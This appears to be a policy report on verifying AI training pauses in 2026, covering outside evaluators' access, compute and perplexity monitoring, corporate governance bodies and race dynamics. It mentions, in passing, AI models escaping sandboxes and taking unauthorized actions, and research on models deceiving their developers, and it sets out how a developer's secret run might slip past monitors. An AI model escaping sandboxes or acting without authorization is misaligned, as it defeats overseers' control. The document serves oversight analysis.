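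Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods secret but a much weaker one for keeping the details of a pause secret, because a reviewer could publish the two dates and a yes or no, and a rival would learn only that the company was running late.

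### Evaluators who stay

An evaluator working inside a company with access to its systems might notice a new training run that a visitor could miss during a few days the company had prepared for. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. The reported terms include no end date.

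People with that access could probably find out whether a large pretraining job was running, even without knowing the model's architecture. But METR has not announced that it is checking the November delay. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Those in the lowest of its three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.

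OpenAI's agreements of November 16 are shorter and narrower. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and about eight more weeks are planned for early 2027. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date. A second METR assessment, of the company's monitors, still depends on an agreement about its scope.

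METR's assignment is the one most relevant to the summer's halts. thezvi quotes terms that let METR sample checkpoints, the models' recorded attempts at tasks and the monitoring records from that run. If dated, these records could show a gap where training had stopped. But METR's task is to find misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A check on a pause would belong in that kind of assessment.

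The rules on talking to staff also limit what assessors can learn. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Under these terms, an assessor is unlikely to come across an engineer's passing remark that a run has started, which would expose a false schedule.

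OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It does give them considerable access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code and training data, among other things. The developers also have some reason to be cautious about outsiders. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

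### Access that depends on goodwill

All of these arrangements depend on an invitation that the developer can decline to renew. On September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the UK's AISI, the Financial Times reported. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, though comparable American organizations got access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist in line with the Trump administration.

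Commentators disagreed about how much a single case shows. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent", and the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". The British government said AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's Astra the week before. TNW suggested judging by Anthropic's next frontier launch. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the exclusion looks more like an exception than a policy.

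This is still a bad sign for checking pauses. An evaluator is most useful when the company would rather not have one, yet Anthropic could leave AISI out without breaking any rule or even giving a reason. Outsiders found out because a newspaper reported it. A better agreement would set a minimum notice period for ending access and let the evaluator announce on the same day that it had been shut out. The public could then draw conclusions from a sudden withdrawal during a pause.

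### Measuring the computers

METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that a reviewer can draw a firm conclusion from data on computing use. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration. But it relied on Anthropic's own figures, and an inspector checking a developer that might lie would need evidence from the machines themselves.

Pretraining leaves a fairly distinctive trace. Thousands of chips work in sync on one job, exchange large amounts of data after each step, and save the weights at intervals. Serving customers consists of many small, largely independent jobs that rise and fall with demand. Someone measuring network traffic and power inside the data centre could therefore often tell the two apart without reading any of the data, and a cloud company renting out the chips is well placed to take these measurements. RL is harder to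 recognize because much of it consists of a model generating attempts at tasks, which looks like serving customers. Most of the halts of summer 2026 concerned RL, so this method would have been less reliable for checking them.

A stricter method would have the chips keep records. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would also have to keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had arrived at those weights, so an undeclared run would leave snapshots that the developer could not account for. The scheme requires trusted software on the chips and a reliable record of who owns them, since a run on unregistered chips would leave nothing to inspect. Repeating part of a training run also rarely reproduces exactly the same numbers, so the inspector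 has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest developer could try to exploit. None of the access terms that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with evaluators in 2026 provides for records of this kind.

How much the errors of such a system would matter depends on how inspectors use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 20 clusters and that a traffic monitor flags 95% of the weeks in which a cluster is pretraining and 5% of the weeks in which it is not. A six-week pause contains 120 cluster-weeks, so an honest developer would still set off about six alarms. A secret run on one cluster would add five or six more, nearly all from the same place. A cluster that was not pretraining would have only about a two-in-a-million chance of being flagged in at least five of the six weeks if false alarms were independent. They would not be, because a permitted job that resembles pretraining,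 such as further training of an existing model on new text, would set off the monitor every week. Inspectors could therefore use the monitor to decide where to look, but somebody would still have to go and see what the job was.

Limits on computing use also weaken over time. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity, pointed out that a very large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer could therefore stay under a fixed limit and still train a much better model than the limit was meant to allow.

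### Perplexity as a public yardstick

This is one attraction of Pachocki's proposal to set limits by perplexity, since it measures the model that comes out and not the computing power that went in. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and perplexity summarizes how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually followed. For a text of N tokens, if pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one,

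log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 means that it gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%. For the model that began solving open mathematical problems, which scored about 0.76, the probability was 47%. In the range where the company expects the next large change, it is about 50%. These steps look small, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

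OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* lists four difficulties with perplexity as a measure. Two of them, that developers use different test data and that the measure misses gains from reasoning, have already come up. The third is that a perplexity score does not correspond to any task people care about. The fourth is that no one knows the lowest possible score, because text is never entirely predictable. As models approach that floor, improvements in perplexity will shrink while each one brings a larger jump in ability, so limits spaced evenly along the scale would permit bigger and bigger jumps.

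PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers said a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, and that Pachocki had set no first limit or date. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, because the published scores come from the company's internal codebase. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it.

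The most serious gap in using perplexity to verify a pause is that it can miss RL training. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In that time the company developed reasoning models, largely through RL, and its products became far more capable. A developer that had promised to halt RL could have continued it throughout that period without any visible effect on its perplexity score.

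Perplexity would be more useful for checking whether developers respect a capability limit than for showing that they have paused training. A score doesn't show when a company trained the model, so two published scores cannot reveal whether it stopped for six weeks in between. If developers agreed not to go below a perplexity of 0.70 until they had better monitors, a single lower score would expose a breach, provided that outside evaluators could test unreleased models.

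### Telling a real hold from a slip in the schedule

Suppose a developer announces that it has put off a pretraining run by six weeks for safety reasons. It may have been ready to start and chosen to wait. It may have been late anyway, because the data or chips were not ready, and presented the delay as a safety measure. Or it may have started the run in secret. The invented figures below illustrate how much each observation would help an outsider tell the first case from the second.

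| Observation | Chance if the developer chose to wait | Chance if it was simply late | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining traffic for six weeks | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| The company moves staff to security work | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| A document written before the start date gives a safety reason for waiting | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Records show chips, data and code ready by the original date | 80% | 10% | 8 |
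| The run starts soon after a named security test succeeds | 60% | 20% | 3 |

An outsider who starts out thinking a deliberate hold and a late project equally likely can multiply the ratios to get the odds of a deliberate hold. Measuring the computers doesn't change the odds, because the pretraining cluster is free for other work in either case. Staff transfers and the early document together raise the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%, and readiness records would raise them to 64 to 1. These odds are somewhat too high, because a company that wanted to pass off a late project as a deliberate hold would probably arrange the staff transfers and the document together.

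Outsiders can make the second and third observations about Anthropic's delay. UA.News reports that the company has reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, and the prospectus gave a security reason in October. Outsiders therefore have fairly good grounds to think Anthropic chose to wait.

Outsiders have much weaker grounds for ruling out a secret run. A company that was training in secret might well have issued the same prospectus and moved the same staff. The traffic measurement that was useless in the first comparison would distinguish these two cases. If a secret run had a 10% chance of going unnoticed, six weeks of measurements with no sign of one would favour the honest explanation by more than nine to one. No outsider has published such a measurement for November.

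Anthropic and METR could fill both gaps without disclosing much. Each month, before any delay was in question, Anthropic could give METR a sealed copy of its training schedule. If Anthropic later announced a pause, METR would open the schedule, compare the dates, check the cluster's job records and publish a short confirmation. METR could do the same on the day the delayed run began.

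## Who inside a company can stop training and keep it stopped

Outside monitoring could show whether training had stopped, but people inside the company decide when it stops and when it starts again. The chief executives announced the most prominent halts of 2026, Sam Altman in a post on X about OpenAI's August pause and Dario Amodei in an essay about Anthropic's November delay. OpenAI has never named the person who approved restarting its largest run on August 28. Both companies have bodies meant to restrain the chief executive, but those bodies' powers over releases are much clearer than their powers over training.

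### The chief executive and the scaling officer

The chief executive of either company can halt training without asking anyone. Lower down, OpenAI's 30-minute rule lets staff stop a single activity after a serious alert. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who approves relevant training and release decisions, interprets the scaling policy and handles reports that someone has broken it. Under the July version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer make the final decision together. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them and does not protect an officer whom the chief executive wants to replace.

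In 2024 Anthropic gave this job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but a long pause could reduce the value of his very large shareholding.

To end its November delay early, Anthropic would probably need the officer's approval, because restarting would be a development decision. It would not need approval from the board or the trust that elects most of the board's members, unless its case for going ahead relied heavily on what rivals were doing. thezvi counts such vetoes among the few commitments in the policy that matter, but reads the whole document as a plan of action because Anthropic can change it at any time.

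### OpenAI's safety committee and foundation

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 as a group of directors advising the rest of the board, and OpenAI (2024) listed Altman as a member. He left the committee later that year. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a release until the company addressed the committee's concerns, according to The Decoder.

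The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of not opposing the change. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee oversees safety practices in development and deployment. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

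That wording leaves the committee's power over training unclear. The committee could argue that stopping a dangerous run is a safeguard it may order. But "up to and including" suggests that blocking a release is the strongest measure it can take. OpenAI has not published the contract that is supposed to give the committee a right to approve safety decisions, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is right.

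The committee has used its power over releases. In an Associated Press interview soon after the reorganization (published in The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?*), Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held back a model. In May 2026, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he said that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates that tracks the reorganization, quotes the testimony but notes that nobody has said when or why the committee acted. Even so, this is the best evidence that an internal body at a frontier developer has made the company wait.

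The foundation has a broader power. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, so it could replace a board that refused to stop training. But in September 2026, the foundation's board consisted of all the company's directors and one other person, Kolter. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the foundation had staff to help it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization".

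It is also unclear whether the committee knew what was happening last summer. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but not whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier sandbox escapes. The committee's four part-time directors can act only on what the company tells them. Still, the committee is more secure than a safety framework because OpenAI promised two attorneys general that it would keep the committee. OpenAI must also notify Delaware before significantly changing its governance. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the same critics at Not For Private Gain, called these terms a substantial improvement on the company's original plan.

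### Anthropic's trust and board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of trustees who have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own new members, most recently Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced. The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It cannot dismiss Amodei itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

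The trust has no reported power to order a halt directly. To stop a training run against Amodei's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them, which could take longer than the run. Neither the trust nor the board has reported stopping any work.

Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, but they cannot outvote the trust on its own seats. The trust, as Anthropic described it in 2023, included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. The prospectus also provides for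 a time when the trust's special share no longer exists.

### Google DeepMind's review councils

Google DeepMind has no comparable body outside its management. Under its 2025 safety framework, internal groups such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Google appoints these groups, can overrule them, and has not reported either council stopping a training run. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a legal structure that would make the lab more independent of Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

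| Body | Can it halt training? | Who appoints it? | Who can overrule it? | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | The company's board | The board; the safety committee on releases | The halts of 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Unclear; it can halt releases | The foundation's board | The foundation's board, by changing its members | Two formal requests to delay models |
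| OpenAI Foundation | Only by replacing the company's directors | Its own board | The attorneys general can object to some changes | Its board removed Altman in 2023, under an earlier structure |
| Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer | Yes | The board appoints the chief executive; the officer is an employee | The board | The halts of 2026 |
| Anthropic's board | Yes | The trust elects the majority; shareholders, led by the founders, elect the rest | The trust, by replacing directors | None |
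| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only through directors, or by rejecting a risk report that relies heavily on rivals' conduct | Its own trustees | A large supermajority of stockholders, under the 2023 design | None |
| Google DeepMind's councils | They can withhold approval of a response plan | Google | Google's management | None |

### The removal of Altman in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been candid with the directors and had hindered their work, as Điệp Anh reported in *Ba nhà nghiên cứu hàng đầu OpenAI đồng loạt từ chức*. The directors had clear legal authority and, unusually, no duty to increase profits for shareholders. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Altman had helped design that arrangement so that the company could resist commercial pressure.

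Altman's removal lasted five days. Three senior researchers resigned on the first day, including Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for Altman's return, as did venture capitalists and employees whose shares depended on a valuation of more than $80 billion. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated Altman, and two of the directors who had voted to remove him resigned.

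The episode shows that a board can have every formal power it needs and still lose if the people who make the company valuable can leave together. A board that halted training against the wishes of its staff and main investor might face the same threat. But the episode is an imperfect test of a pause, because the directors did not publicly object to any particular model and gave employees almost no reasons for their decision. Staff who were themselves worried about a model might support a board that stopped training it and explained why.

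Dismissing a chief executive also forces everyone to take sides at once, while delaying one model threatens nobody's job. That may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance. One of its members, Adam D'Angelo, had voted to remove Altman and stayed on the board after Altman returned.

Anthropic's customers and investors asked whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel told them it could not. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes a company spokesperson who stressed that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could still happen. The trust's inability to remove the chief executive reassured investors, but it also makes the trust slower to act if Amodei wants to continue training and the trustees do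 not.

### Staff who resign, sign or refuse

Researchers have informal power over training because a company cannot train a frontier model without them. Google employees used similar power in 2018, when about 4,000 signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. But a company can give up a single contract much more easily than it can stop developing its main product.

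Resignations over AI safety have had less visible results. By the summer of 2024, about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI at OpenAI remained, according to the former employee Daniel Kokotajlo in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He said the others had not coordinated their departures but were "individually giving up". Their exits drew attention to AI safety, but OpenAI did not announce a training halt in response. Some of them joined Anthropic. Resignations can also make a later pause harder to trust, because the people most likely to object to an early restart have left.

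The threat of further departures may work better. OpenAI lost several more safety leaders in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. As an outsider, he is guessing at the company's motives, but the guess is plausible. Three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed said that nearly 400 employees had signed a July petition for an industry-wide slowdown. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September over concerns its own researchers had raised.

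By late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones entirely, according to an Axios column reposted by Ya Libnan. The column gives no numbers, so the group that wanted a complete stop may be small. Amodei's essay, published days after the original report, confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its releases and delayed pretraining. Anthropic had disclosed the delay in October, so the report cannot have caused it, but the employees' opinions may have contributed.

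Employees who want a pause are also best able to protect it, since they would notice a secret run and have a reason to speak up. But many of them own shares, which gave OpenAI's staff a reason to oppose their board in 2023. Refusing to work will also disrupt a developer less as its models take over more of the coding and research.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on monitoring its models. On October 8 they published a letter to the company's board and safety bodies. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests (*Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, The Straits Times). Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI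 had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, via Scripps News). The letter said Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said the "significant breach of trust" went beyond what the letter had described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would keep forgiving good-faith mistakes. It gave no details, citing the privacy of employment matters.

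Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers may have shared something that OpenAI's rules prohibited, believing that this was part of their safety work. They had worried that the company might use the dismissals to justify keeping outside assessors out, but OpenAI signed agreements with four assessment organizations in November.

For a pause, the effect on other employees matters more than the motive. An engineer who saw a halted run restart would have to decide whether they were allowed to tell METR, knowing that three colleagues had lost their jobs in a dispute about sharing information. OpenAI could reduce the fear of talking to assessors, without reopening the case, by publishing a short list of facts that any employee may always give them, starting with whether a paused run has resumed.

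### Channels for reporting a broken promise

Anthropic's policy lets staff report a violation anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives a summary every quarter. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. An update Anthropic posted in March added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

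These channels cover violations of the scaling policy, which did not require the November delay. An engineer who saw pretraining begin early might therefore have nothing to report under the policy, even if Anthropic had broken a public promise. The company could fix this by extending the channels to any pause it has announced.

Since January 2026 a California statute, SB 53, has also protected employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the statute to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. A private evaluator such as METR is not among the protected recipients, so Korbak's conversations with it would probably not have been protected.

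A developer can also face penalties under SB 53 for breaking its own published framework. But Not For Private Gain points out that the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the statute, lacks the Preparedness Framework's requirement to stop development at the Critical threshold. An employee who reported that OpenAI had ignored that requirement might therefore struggle to show that the company broke the law.

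### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner. The listing did not change what Anthropic's directors must consider, because the company was already a public benefit corporation. They must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, so they may approve a costly pause but need not. OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule on paper, because on safety and security they may consider only the company's mission.

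Delaware law makes it easier for shareholders to challenge that balance once a company is listed. Before a listing, shareholders need at least 2% of the stock to sue. Afterwards, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion. An investor angry about a pause or one worried about safety could sue, but people without shares could not. A director who had no personal stake in the decision, was well informed and had a sensible reason would usually win.

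Anthropic has also warned investors in its filing that its corporate structure may lead to choices that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This disclosure would make a pause easier to defend in court. Because the founders hold 50.1% of the vote, public shareholders also cannot vote out directors for slowing down.

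The financial incentives work against a pause. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder kept about 240 million shares after the listing, or 3.2% of the common stock offered to the public. At the expected valuation, each stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars, so a fall of a few percent in the share price would cost a founder more than a billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal motive but gives the charities the same interest in a high price. Directors can also own shares, and the prospectus mentioned a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell, one of the two members of the board's safety committee. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they are better placed than its directors to judge whether training should restart.

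A stock market listing might also affect who at OpenAI can stop training. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that, after a listing, the foundation would keep its control over directors and the safety committee would keep its contractual rights.

### Can a company bind itself through a body it creates?

The case against relying on an internal body is that the company decides who sits on it, what it learns and whether it continues to exist. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one of its members. Most internal bodies also rely on information from the managers they are supposed to restrain. Managers who want to resume training can tell the body that a repair is finished, and they may sincerely believe it, as OpenAI's engineers did about their own repair on July 7.

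The case for relying on internal bodies is that companies routinely create bodies that can bind them. A founder who gives a trust the right to elect directors cannot simply take it back. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust hold special shares that give them this right, and the promises to the attorneys general make OpenAI's arrangement even harder to undo. Kolter's two requests show that a committee can slow a company down without a public fight.

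The second argument is stronger for releases than for training. A release is a single event with a date, so a committee can insist on seeing the evidence first, but training goes on all the time in many runs, and nobody has to ask the committee before starting one. A developer could give its safety body comparable power over training by requiring the body's written consent to start any run above a given size and to resume any run stopped over a safety concern. This rule would need to be in a charter or contract that management could not amend alone.

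Fan and Nguyen propose to go further and amend corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI startups. A statute would stop a company from abolishing the committee, but it would not make the members independent or well informed. The trustees and directors would still need staff willing to carry out an order to stop, which OpenAI's board did not have in 2023.

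## Whether one company can stop while others continue

A board or committee with clear power over training would still have to decide whether to pause while rivals continued. When Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026, it argued that one developer stopping alone could leave the world less safe. If that is right, outsiders should expect any pause by a single company to be short, and they might not want a long one.

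### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, a situation in which choices that make sense for each party add up to a bad result for everyone. Its reasoning depends on four premises:

1. Leads at the frontier are short, so even a modest pause can use one up.
2. Rivals will carry on when one developer stops, so the pause gives the lead away.
3. The developers who gain take fewer precautions than the one that stopped.
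4. A developer that falls behind loses its ability to do useful safety research and to influence how others build AI.

If all four hold, the public is in at least as much danger as before. In February this was still a forecast, though Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes a company executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member contrasted the new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

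Anthropic's old pledge to pause already made some allowance for what others did. According to GovAI, a footnote in the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version extended this to any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI also gives a reason for dropping the pledge that has little to do with rivals. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force a pause. A promise to pause can therefore make a company's reports about its own models less reliable.

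### How much lead a pause costs

Amodei has given rough figures for the first premise. In his November essay he put the usual gap between American companies at a few months or less, and their usual lead over Chinese developers at no more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a lead over an American rival. The same delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

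The real loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic continued some research during the delay. But each week of delay now loses more progress than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress in late 2026 equals about 12 weeks of progress in late 2025. The rapid progress that makes Amodei want to slow down also means his company would lose more by slowing down alone.

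Events in 2026 give the second premise only partial support. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is a large loss, but it came from delaying a release, and Anthropic could still use the model itself during the delay.

OpenAI's halts seem to have set it back less. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported in August that the company would eventually release Astra despite pausing parts of the work, and Altman made clear he wanted to do so soon. OpenAI published the safety results supporting the release on September 1, 25 days after the halt began. After Amodei's September essay, the blogger Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier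 and that others would struggle to catch up. These were also the two developers known to have paused training that summer. However, the effects of losing a few weeks of training might take months to show, and companies with a comfortable lead are the most able to pause.

The United States' lead over China is harder to judge. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks it is larger than Amodei allows and that the United States has other ways to hold Chinese developers back. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the country cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead refers to, how large it must be, and how a small advantage in models would become military dominance. Manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too, and he questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh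 them. Losing six weeks to a pause matters little if a few months' lead has little effect, and if such a lead decides everything, the models are probably dangerous enough for six weeks of safety work to be worth a great deal.

### What investors made of the delay

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on November 30, up 15.9% on the day. Index funds had to buy the stock by the close, and traders who knew this had a reason to buy earlier in the day, so the timing of the rise doesn't show how much of it came from those purchases and how much from investors' reaction to the delay.

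Investors could also have known of the delay from the October prospectus, which warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The new information on November 30 was the length of the delay, the 14-day rule for new models, and Amodei's call for binding rules on the whole industry. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called those rules "regulatory capture", because large developers could afford to comply and start-ups could not. Investors who agreed with him would have had a reason to buy unrelated to the pause. The price suggests that few investors thought a six-week pause would make Anthropic lose its position, but it can't show what a six-month pause would do.

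### Who gains when a careful company stops

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, was halting some of its own work for much of the summer, so if Anthropic had stopped alone in August, much of the benefit would have gone to a company that was also being unusually cautious. The third premise fits other rivals better. Meta was speeding up in August, and on the day its chief scientist signed a letter about slowing AI, Mark Zuckerberg said the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Yet Meta had promised in 2025 to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk, as Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the company in an August letter demanding a pause.

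Identifying the careful developers is also hard. Most of the unauthorized actions in AISI's August report came from an Anthropic model. Every company can sincerely believe that its rivals are more reckless, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will pause.

The fourth premise, about influence, is weaker than it looks. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's good practices. He asks recruits to tell the firms they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those firms then become much more interested in the reasons they gave. As thezvi notes, Amodei accepts that a company can set this example from second place. Losing access to the most capable models would still hurt safety research, since some faults appear only in them.

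Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, wrote that developers were "not in a Prisoners Dilemma", because one lab stopping makes it easier for others to stop. He added that this depended on how dangerous the situation was. thezvi, who quoted the comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, did not yet agree, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

So far, rivals have followed one another on measures less demanding than a pause. On September 12 Altman matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators within hours. On November 30 OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on capability, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact, but neither response included a matching delay. The six-week delay may have been too short, or announced too recently, to test Irving's claim.

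### Models of technology races

A simple game with invented figures shows why people who agree on the facts can disagree about stopping alone. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both pause or both race, each expects 50. If only one races, it expects 80 and the other 20. Racing can also cause an accident in which each developer loses L. The chance of an accident is 10% if one races and 15% if both do, assuming that a single racing developer creates most of the danger.

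| Cost of an accident to each developer (L) | Both pause | Only one races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 each | Racer 60, pauser 0 | 20 each | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 400 | 50 each | Racer 40, pauser −20 | −10 each | Do what the rival does |
| 800 | 50 each | Racer 0, pauser −60 | −70 each | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When L is 200, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios described the companies' position. Both would be better off pausing together, but each gains by racing. Once L passes 300, neither wants to race against a rival that has really stopped, and the game becomes an assurance game. Above 600, each company does better to stop even if its rival continues.

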